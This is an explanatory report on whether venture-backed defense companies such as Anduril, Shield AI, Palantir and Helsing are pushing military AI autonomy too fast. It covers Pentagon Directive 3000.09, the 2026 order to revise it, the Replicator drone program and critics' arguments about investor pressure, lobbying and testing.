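# Are Venture-Backed Defense Companies Pushing Military AI Autonomy Unsafely Fast?

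## The companies, their products and the rules on autonomous weapons

Anduril, Shield AI and Palantir in the United States and Helsing in Germany sell software and weapons that let machines do more of the work of finding and striking targets. All four grew with money from venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and expect a few very large successes to pay for many failures. Arms-control critics argue that these investors' need for fast growth puts unready weapons into service and weakens the rules on their use. Founders, investors and Pentagon leaders reply that buying weapons slowly is more dangerous. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025.

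### What the companies sell

Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual-reality firm Oculus, started Anduril in 2017 with a group that included several former Palantir employees. Its central product, Lattice, is software that combines feeds from cameras, radars and drones into one picture, labels the objects in it and sends tasks to machines. Ghost is a small surveillance helicopter drone that flies its own route and keeps its camera on an object, while people decide how to act on the images. Altius is a family of tube-launched drones, some of which carry sensors and others a warhead. Fury, an uncrewed jet, first flew in October 2025. The Air Force wants such jets to accompany crewed fighters and carry missiles, with a person deciding when to fire them.

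Anduril's Altius drone can recognize and track targets, coordinate with other drones through Lattice and carry out a whole mission while a person only supervises, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. That limit depends partly on operating procedure, which a military can change.

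Shield AI, founded in 2015, makes Hivemind, software that pilots aircraft even where jamming has cut off satellite navigation and the radio link to the ground. Hivemind mainly handles flying, which includes holding formation, avoiding obstacles and replanning the route. People set the mission and decide on any attack. The company also makes the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands on its tail and finds targets for other weapons to hit.

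Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, software that puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. It marks objects that image-recognition software classifies as vehicles or launchers, and helps staff officers match a target with a weapon in range. Officers approve the target and order the strike. Palantir began as a venture-backed company, but its shares have traded publicly since 2020.

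Helsing began in 2021 with software for existing military equipment and now also builds the HX-2, a strike drone. If jamming breaks the radio link, the HX-2 can use its camera and onboard software to find the target again and finish the attack. Helsing promises that a person stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person in the loop must approve an attack, while a person on the loop can only stop one.

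### One strike, four steps

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher hidden near a forest road. A surveillance drone searches the road by itself and sends back images, and software marks one shape as a probable launcher. A person or a machine then chooses whether to attack that object. If the choice is to attack, an armed drone can time its dive and steer into the launcher unaided. The Pentagon classifies a weapon mainly by whether a person or the machine makes the choice to attack.

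| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Machine or operator searches | Machine searches | Machine searches |
| Identifying | Machine suggests, operator checks | Machine identifies, operator can watch | Machine identifies |
| Choosing | Operator selects the target | Machine selects, operator can overrule | Machine selects, within limits set before launch |
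| Firing | Machine may time the shot and home in | Machine fires, operator can abort | Machine fires |

These classes come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes supervised weapons, whose operators can intervene but do not have to. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. A drone that hunts for any tank of that model in a given area is therefore autonomous, even though a person picked both the model and the area.

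The boundary is unclear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive leaves open whether the drones may now search for them one by one under the original order.

Autonomous flight and autonomous attack are separate capabilities. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, drones could correct their own flight paths after losing the radio signal, but operators had selected the targets on their screens. Israel's Harpy drone lacked modern image recognition in the early 1990s, but it could detect and attack radar transmitters by itself, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon. More recently, Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U as selecting and attacking targets without an operator. A buyer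 therefore cannot tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a company's aircraft selects its own targets or an operator does.

A person's approval also guarantees little if there is no time to think. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This concern applies to software that recommends targets to people, as Maven does, as well as to weapons that select their own targets. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably has little effect on such software when it is separate from a weapon.

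### How a startup sells a weapon to the Pentagon

A new weapon normally starts with a written requirement from one of the military services. The service plans its funding request to Congress about two years before the money arrives. It then holds a competition, pays the winner to develop the weapon, tests the result and signs a production contract. Procurement rules on accounting and pricing apply throughout. The five large traditional contractors, known as the primes (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman), have whole departments to handle these rules.

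A startup can often win a small award to build a prototype. But if nobody budgeted for production two years earlier, there is no contract, however good the prototype was, and the company has to pay its engineers with investors' money while it waits. Many run out of money. People in the industry call the gap between prototype and production contract the valley of death.

Other Transaction agreements can help companies move from prototype to production. These Pentagon contracts are exempt from most standard procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate terms such as accounting requirements and software rights. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and completed the work, the Pentagon can proceed to production without holding another competition. This saves months, though Congress still has to provide the money.

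The Pentagon made about 1,700 awards of this kind in 2019. In 2024 there were 7,400 agreements, worth $18 billion. The records behind these counts do not reliably show which prototypes went into production, and they can obscure which firm did the work when the money passes through a consortium (a group of companies under one manager). These gaps make it hard to tell how often the quick route has delivered a weapon to troops.

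The exemption covers only procurement rules. Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of contract type, and its definition of fielding expressly includes prototypes that troops use in operations.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It permits autonomous weapons if they meet certain conditions. The best known is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

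The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic considers it one of the policy's flaws. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has said that the phrase does not require manual control, so a person could assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive's text does not require this.

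The directive is more concrete about testing. Developers must verify hardware and software, and the weapon must undergo operational testing, which means trials with ordinary troops under realistic combat conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or get new input from the operator. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. The aim is to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and the directive explicitly states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

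Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. Non-lethal systems such as jammers are exempt when used against equipment.

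The classification therefore matters to companies like Anduril, because a drone intended only to attack targets an operator has selected needs no senior review, but adding an autonomous mode would require it. When the Pentagon develops a weapon, the directive calls for one review before development and another before fielding. A company that develops a weapon with investors' money and sells it finished may face only the second review, after it has made most of the design choices.

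The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The waiver lifts only the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive's separate requirements for testing and human judgment still apply, at least on paper. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

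Congress has added some reporting duties. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It must also brief them within 30 days of changing the directive, and report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public learns much less. Just Security found that no report has shown the United States fielding a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

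### The revision ordered in 2026

In an AI strategy memo issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo left Directive 3000.09 in force, but five months later President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive.

That order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. It did not require him to loosen any particular rule. The update must fit a policy that calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI, so it could loosen or tighten the rules. The memorandum also bars companies from keeping the ability to disable an AI system that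 troops depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that thought a use unsafe could not stop it by switching the system off, which makes the Pentagon's own rules more important.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. He argued, largely on military grounds, that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, after which a host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could try to bring this about by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that Gallego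 wanted answers by June 26.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, which members approved 18–9 according to Breaking Defense (2026), would put much of the existing policy into law, including the directive's review process, and spell out what human judgment requires. Its main requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), are that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The operational test office, which independently oversees realistic trials for the Pentagon, would have to confirm that weapons work as expected. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch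 a nuclear weapon.

The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would set up a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The House draft is looser and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. Both were committee drafts, and the final law may differ substantially from either.

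The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. As of early December, it was unclear whether Hegseth had issued a revised directive or what any revision said. One could exist without public reports, since the required briefing to Congress can be held in private. The 2023 version is the latest one whose wording is known.

The Pentagon plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's mission would be to build up uncrewed forces rapidly and at low cost. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities to the command if Congress does not pass the legislation it needs.

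## The case for speed and the results of the Replicator program

The planned command reflects a long-standing argument by founders, investors and Pentagon leaders that the United States is in more danger from getting new weapons late than from getting imperfect ones early. The Pentagon tested that argument with Replicator, which it announced in August 2023. The program's goal was to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems (ones cheap enough to lose in combat) within two years.

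### Slow procurement and private risk

At a dinner in 1993, Pentagon leaders told defense executives that the post-Cold War budget could not support all their companies. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told the Senate in *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2025) that the number of major contractors has since fallen from 51 to five, known as the primes. He said that companies specializing in defense received 6% of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86% now. Their one customer often pays them on cost-plus terms, which cover whatever the work costs and add a profit. A contractor that works slowly therefore loses little and may earn more.

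Anduril made a similar case in its 2022 manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*. According to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), the company blamed budgeting rules from the early 1960s, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara designed for efficiency and predictability because he did not expect technological surprises from the Soviet Union. Anduril's CEO, Brian Schimpf, told Anduril investor David George in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (2025) that a new missile takes about 12 years to get from concept to troops. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, notes that Russian jamming can make a drone obsolete in Ukraine in as little as three months.

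Delay can also kill soldiers. During the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered thousands of mine-resistant trucks, although no senior official supported the plan. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history of Replicator by Kathleen Hicks, who started the program as deputy defense secretary, and her speechwriter, reports that casualties in the trucks were about 75% lower than in Humvees. But government auditors attributed the trucks' success partly to proven technology and commercially available products. Autonomous weapons depend on newer technology, so the trucks are weaker evidence for rushing such weapons into use.

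Anduril's remedy is to finish developing products before selling them. In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, Schimpf (2023) told a House subcommittee that weapons would be cheaper and better if companies developed them "on our own dime". He asked for contests between working products, each ending in a substantial contract. Under this approach, investors rather than taxpayers lose money if a product fails, but troops who use a faulty weapon and civilians near its targets still bear the physical risk.

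The usual history of the dinner may also be wrong. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Myths of the Last Supper* argues that the defense industry was already weak in the 1980s and that its companies merged for much the same reasons as those in other industries. It also argues that successive governments chose low prices over spare factory capacity and cut the staff who manage contracts. If this account is right, loosening the rules for private companies will not be enough, and the Pentagon also needs more engineers and skilled buyers of its own.

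People who want faster procurement do not all want less testing. Schimpf complained that the United States tests hypersonic weapons four times a year while China runs hundreds of tests, so every American test has to go well and takes long to prepare. That is an argument for testing more often. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, was more critical of testing. His *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024) listed "slow, onerous verification, certification, and testing burdens" among the causes of low production. Schimpf also objected that after each failure, the Pentagon adds offices to check a program's work. He would let program managers weigh the risks and answer to senior leaders. This would save time, but managers who want their program to succeed are poorly placed to judge whether it is ready.

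### Cheap weapons to deter China

Brose told the House committee on China that, in war games, the United States runs out of critical munitions in less than a week. The Pentagon planned to buy only 118 long-range anti-ship missiles in fiscal year 2024. Production of such missiles is hard to expand because it requires special parts and scarce workers. Brose argued that autonomous weapons made from commercial parts could enlarge the arsenal much sooner. Anduril, for example, shapes the body of one cruise missile with a process also used to make acrylic bathtubs.

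Hicks applied the same reasoning to China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, promising to counter "mass with mass of our own". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that many cheap drones are meant to spread American firepower over more targets, and that an enemy may have to spend an expensive interceptor on each one. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, has described filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to create a "hellscape" for an invading fleet. The United States would only have to keep China from using the air and sea there, not control them itself. Chinese leaders might not invade if they expected heavy losses.

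Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, pressed from inside the government for faster adoption of AI. He was the first chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Defense Department, and said the department had "an innovation adoption problem" rather than a shortage of innovation. He then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the military to be ready for AI by 2025. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would comply, but they also wanted the weapons properly tested and a human to authorize each weapon's use.

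CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. The report found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, but the public could not see his financial disclosures. His financial stake is a reason to check the commission's advice against sources with less to gain, though it does not show that the advice was wrong.

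A contest of numbers might favor China. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase, said at the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) event that China and Malaysia do almost all the processing of most critical minerals, which drone batteries need. Distances are also far greater in the Pacific than in Ukraine, and the Congressional Research Service questioned whether Replicator's drones had the range and could cope with the weather.

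Schimpf also argued that autonomous weapons might deter an enemy because they keep American troops out of danger, which makes it politically easier for the United States to fight. But that could also make an American president more willing to use force. War games that count missiles cannot show which effect is larger.

### A duty to help

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley owes much of its success to the United States and that its engineers have an obligation to help defend it. They criticize the industry for putting its talent into consumer apps and avoiding military work. In 2018, for instance, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse.

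Investors have made a similar appeal. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has a fund called American Dynamism for companies it thinks serve the national interest. George, a partner at the firm, ended his interview with Schimpf by thanking him "as your investor, but more importantly, for all of America". Schimpf said "it is unethical to not apply these technologies to these problems".

The Google protesters objected to their company taking part in war at all. But someone can accept the duty to help and still oppose a particular weapon. An engineer who believes that a democracy deserves good weapons has every reason to insist that they work, so accepting the duty does not settle how much testing is enough. The people who argue for this duty also profit when governments buy weapons, although that does not make them insincere.

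### Who should decide to kill

Executives who favor military autonomy disagree about which decisions people must still make. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded Shield AI, takes the stricter view that using lethal force is a moral decision people must always make. In 2024, he said that nobody in Congress wanted weapons to make that decision.

Luckey questioned such an absolute rule soon afterward, asking where the moral high ground was in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. If a smarter weapon would spare the bus, a ban on machine decisions could lead to more deaths. An Anduril spokesperson told TechCrunch that Luckey did not mean that companies should program robots to kill on their own. Trae Stephens, an Anduril co-founder and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, said that Anduril's technology keeps an accountable person in the loop for every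 decision that could involve lethal force. Schimpf says the commander who uses a weapon is accountable for its effects.

The person who is accountable does not have to be the one who picks the target. A commander could be accountable for a drone that chose among enemy tanks by itself, which Directive 3000.09 permits under certain conditions. Tseng's rule, taken literally, would prohibit that drone, but Schimpf's would allow it. Stephens's statement fits either position, depending on what he means by "in the loop".

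Critics can reply that accountability comes too late to help the people on the bus. The land mine is also a low standard, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they cause. A weapon that recognizes a bus in trials may also fail to recognize one in combat. Allen, who supports wider use of drones, said that almost all current AI performs very poorly in unpredictable situations outside its training data. He concluded that human judgment about when to send a weapon would become more important as machines took over the attack itself.

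### From Hicks to Hegseth

Hicks treated speed and restraint as compatible. She signed the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 seven months before she announced Replicator, and promised that the program would follow the department's responsible approach to AI. In their history, Hicks and Sherman complain that many offices could each stop a program but none could ensure its success. They count testers among the officials whose cooperation a program needs, and concede that some of the offices' checks might be vital. Their solution was to bring the offices together early so that each could get what it needed to approve the program.

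In November 2025, Hegseth told defense executives that the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase wastes money or disappoints. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in combat, for instance because a weapon arrived too late. The trade makes sense for a cheap surveillance drone that sometimes breaks. But a defect in an autonomous weapon could make it attack the wrong target, so accepting more acquisition risk can also increase operational risk.

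Hegseth said in the same speech that "speed and volume will rule," according to The Washington Times (2025). He also announced the end of the Pentagon's main process for approving written requirements. He applied the same thinking in his AI strategy memo two months later.

### What Replicator set out to buy

Hicks's staff first called the project a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". They left its subject, attritable autonomous systems, out of the charter they circulated within the Pentagon. Hicks announced the goal publicly before anyone had chosen the drones, to keep officials from delaying or weakening the plan. The target was "multiple thousands" by August 2025, in several domains such as air and sea.

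The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the work, while the military services nominated systems and ran most of the purchases. Hicks took the requirement from commanders in the Pacific and skipped the usual approval process. According to Aditi Kumar, then the unit's deputy director, the team combined products ready to scale up with new ones that might fail. Including the new products was meant to help new companies build factories, but it made a two-year deadline harder to meet.

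Replicator started without its own budget line. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other programs, obtained $200 million in the 2024 budget and requested $500 million for 2025. Haley and colleagues found that the military services resisted when they learned they would pay for much of the program.

The drones the Pentagon named included AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Anduril supplied the Altius-600 and a surveillance drone, the Ghost-X. Performance Drone Works supplied another surveillance drone, the C-100. Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, was reportedly also selected. The Pentagon chose seven companies to work on software for autonomy and for directing groups of drones. It has kept the full list of systems secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many were weapons or whether any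 could select their own targets.

### Hundreds instead of thousands

At the Brookings event in August 2025, Allen said the program had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier, with thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service cites one former official for the same figure. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* reports that other current and former officials also suggested hundreds. More drones may have arrived between Allen's departure and the deadline, but the Pentagon has not published a count showing that it met the goal.

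According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarized in Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, much of the trouble came from the products. Some were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in the numbers needed. A Switchblade 600 costs well over $100,000. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of drones from different makers together. Kumar agreed that software had turned out to be the real challenge. Her team had first focused on hardware, and it took about six months just to gather the Pentagon's scattered data in a usable form.

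People close to the program gave The Washington Times other explanations. Some blamed procurement rules, and others said the Defense Innovation Unit had favored newcomers whose prototypes were not ready for production. One former official said the Trump administration had given Replicator low priority because it began under Biden. Another said the services had cut their purchases during the change of government. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned the House Armed Services Committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's culture and business practices made the program less likely to succeed.

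These accounts partially support the case for speed. Budget rules delayed funding, and rivalry between offices hindered the program. But senior backing and a shortcut around the requirements process could not make unfinished products ready. Testing was also a bottleneck, partly because of a shortage of suitable ranges. Haley and colleagues found that the Pentagon had built most of its ranges for crewed vehicles, and that the shortage made it harder to verify that drones met their contracts. More suitable ranges would have made the program faster and safer.

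The missed deadline does not show that the Pentagon fielded unsafe weapons, and in some cases technical problems may have kept it from fielding drones that were not ready. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, called the delay predictable and said the main question was how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk. Too little information about Replicator is public to answer that question. Members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting details, and the Pentagon's inspector general opened an inquiry in July 2024 that was still under way in January 2026.

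Defenders judge Replicator by how it changed the Pentagon's buying habits. Allen said that an Army brigade with no modern drones received Switchblades and two kinds of surveillance drone, and that after exercises its commander counted them among his most lethal systems. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. At the same event, General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, defended this approach of giving troops a "60% solution" quickly and letting them find out what works. That is reasonable in an exercise, where troops can learn from a failure with little harm, but in combat an autonomous weapon's missing 40% could include the ability to recognize civilians.

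According to Allen, Replicator also helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats from new suppliers. Doug Beck, who led the Defense Innovation Unit, saw Hegseth's reforms as the next step in the same transformation. Most of these judgments come from people who ran the program. Haley and colleagues, one of whom had worked for the unit, also saw early promise but left open whether others could repeat the process.

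### Replicator's successors

By autumn 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. "It's alive," Paparo said that December, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*. The group was running war games and live exercises and working on larger one-way attack drones, which suit the Pacific better than the short-range drones common in Ukraine. A separate program, Drone Dominance, buys smaller ones.

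The group had $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. The Trump administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion essay in Defense One, reports that only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The rest depended on the uncertain passage of a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The group would have up to five years to commit the money, so it could wait for technology to mature. But it lacked the contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to spend that much quickly.

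The group has tried to correct Replicator's early focus on hardware by developing software that can run on many kinds of cheap drone. Shield AI, for instance, is due to install its Hivemind software in a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. If such software works, one operator could direct far more weapons. Defense One's essay warned that no person could approve every action when thousands of machines operate at once, and that the Pentagon was committing the money before settling the rules.

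In a speech at Quantico on September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a full combatant command for autonomous warfare, the military's twelfth, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. He had first planned a smaller command within an existing one. Replicator had to persuade the services to pay for drones and adopt them, while the new command would give autonomous weapons their own four-star advocate.

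## The case that venture funding makes military AI less safe

Hegseth's procurement reforms gave founders and investors much of what they had asked for. Critics think the reforms are better for investors than for troops or civilians. These critics say the pressure to grow leads companies to make big promises, sell early and push for looser rules, so weapons reach troops before anyone understands them well.

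### How a fund's deadlines could affect a weapon

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes this argument in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), starting with how venture funds make money. Fund managers raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, buy shares in startups and aim to sell them at a profit within 10 to 12 years. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so a successful company may have to return 50 or 100 times the original investment to make up for the rest.

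Defense startups have fewer ways than software startups to earn their investors a large return. Investors in a software startup can often make 10 or 15 times their money by selling it to a larger company. Selling a defense startup usually returns one or two times the investment, because a prime contractor's share price falls if it pays more. To deliver a large return, a defense startup therefore has to grow big enough to go public, which takes large government contracts.

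Those contracts come slowly. Startups raise money every 12 to 18 months and need a higher valuation each time, but most of the Pentagon used to take 18 to 24 months to finalize a contract. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, early leaders of the Defense Innovation Unit, wrote that no chief executive in this position could "wait for the earth to circle the sun twice". An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a company with no contract to show investors has a reason to exaggerate what its product will do. Anduril's Schimpf similarly warned in June 2026 that founders who raise cheap capital "put expectations through the roof of what you can deliver on" (Garfinkle, 2026, *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*).

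The companies and their backers also try to change how the Pentagon buys technology. In June 2023, 13 of them, including Founders Fund, Anduril and Palantir, asked Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to modernize the department and set up a fund for technologies that companies had already demonstrated. More than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture firms, and they typically press for more spending on new technology in general. Schwarz fears that if the military copies the startups' tolerance for failure, it will come to accept flawed AI products that will harm civilians.

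The early steps of this argument are well documented, but looser procurement rules do not automatically make weapons less safe. Palantir's 2016 lawsuit against the Army, which Schwarz presents as a way of forcing the market open, relied on an existing law that tells the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own, and the judge sided with the company. Many other rules that Congress has relaxed concern prices. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, describes a 1962 law that makes contractors certify their cost data when there is too little competition. The law originally covered contracts above $100,000 and now covers only those above $10 million. Taxpayers may overpay as a result, but the higher threshold does not make the weapon itself worse.

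Other contract terms can affect safety. Other Transaction agreements often let companies keep more of the rights to their technology, and Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can obtain the data it needs to check proprietary systems. In 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit reviewed worksheets in which contractors described their safeguards. It found that the contractors tended to omit sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon depended on them to monitor themselves. The unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website in 2025. Brose's complaint to Congress about testing burdens is more direct evidence that a venture-backed company wanted lighter checks.

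Fear of war could also explain much of the hurry. One team at Anduril uses the slogan "China 27", meaning that it ignores any weapon that wouldn't be ready for a war with China in 2027. Schwarz considers the Chinese threat exaggerated, and points out that investors can profit from a plausible crisis even if it never happens. But Pentagon planners, who have no fund to repay, worry about the same war.

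Schwarz does not compare the failure rates of venture-backed weapons with those of other weapons, so the last step of the argument remains a prediction. Replicator's unfinished products support only the earlier claim that companies sell too soon. Prime contractors have also sold flawed weapons without venture money. The F-35 fighter took 23 years from conception to approval for full-rate production and still has serious design flaws, according to the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*. Schwarz accepts that the military might benefit from more agility and that some autonomy may help in combat, but she doubts that buying startups' AI products faster and in larger numbers is the way to gain those benefits.

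### Lobbying and officials from the industry

In *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 investigation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, journalist Bernice Yeung reports that nine AI contractors increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60% from 2022 to 2024. Yeung notes that the traditional prime contractors still spend far more. She chose companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a winner, so the figures are not limited to startups.

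Toh and Ayoub give figures for individual companies, which make it possible to compare lobbying with defense sales.

| Company | Lobbying, 2025 | Defense revenue, fiscal year 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | $0.15 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | $35 billion | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | $4.87 |

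Palantir spent about 30 times as much on lobbying as Lockheed for each dollar of defense revenue. Some of that lobbying probably concerned its large business with civilian agencies, and a young company has to spend money on access that an established prime contractor gained decades ago. Palantir's spending had roughly doubled since 2020 and Anduril's had tripled, while Lockheed's and RTX's had fallen slightly. These totals don't show whether lobbyists asked for contracts, faster purchases or weaker safety rules.

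Defenders of the industry can reply that governments decide what to buy and how to use it. The Pentagon is the only buyer for many American weapons, and Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of how a company raises its money. The Pentagon also sought out these companies. Defense Secretary Ash Carter traveled to Stanford in 2015 to announce the office that became the Defense Innovation Unit, and said he wanted to rebuild ties with Silicon Valley. Frank Kendall, who worked at the Pentagon for decades under both parties, told Yeung that militaries adopt any technology that gives them an advantage. On this view, investors respond to demand that would exist without them.

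Critics answer that the people who decide what military AI to buy and how to limit it increasingly come from the industry. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, was a senior director at Anduril. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg co-founded and led a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm backs Anduril and Shield AI, sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the department. In 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's Sankar, as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise on AI.

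Obadal promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances, and the Army says the four executives have no role in its contracts with companies. But recusal works best for decisions about a single company. A general rule that speeds up purchases or shortens tests can raise the value of a whole portfolio without the conflict being visible in any one contract. Feinberg's office is especially important because the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, though Yeung does not accuse Feinberg of misusing that power. Primes have also hired former officials and placed their own people in government for decades, so this part of the critics' case applies to arms makers in general as much as to venture capital.

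### High valuations and fragile suppliers

Venture firms put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the same quarter of 2024, according to PitchBook data cited by Garfinkle. The totals depend heavily on what counts as defense technology. PitchBook counted about $17 billion in the first quarter of 2025, while Lazarus (2026), in *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*, gives $17.9 billion for that entire year.

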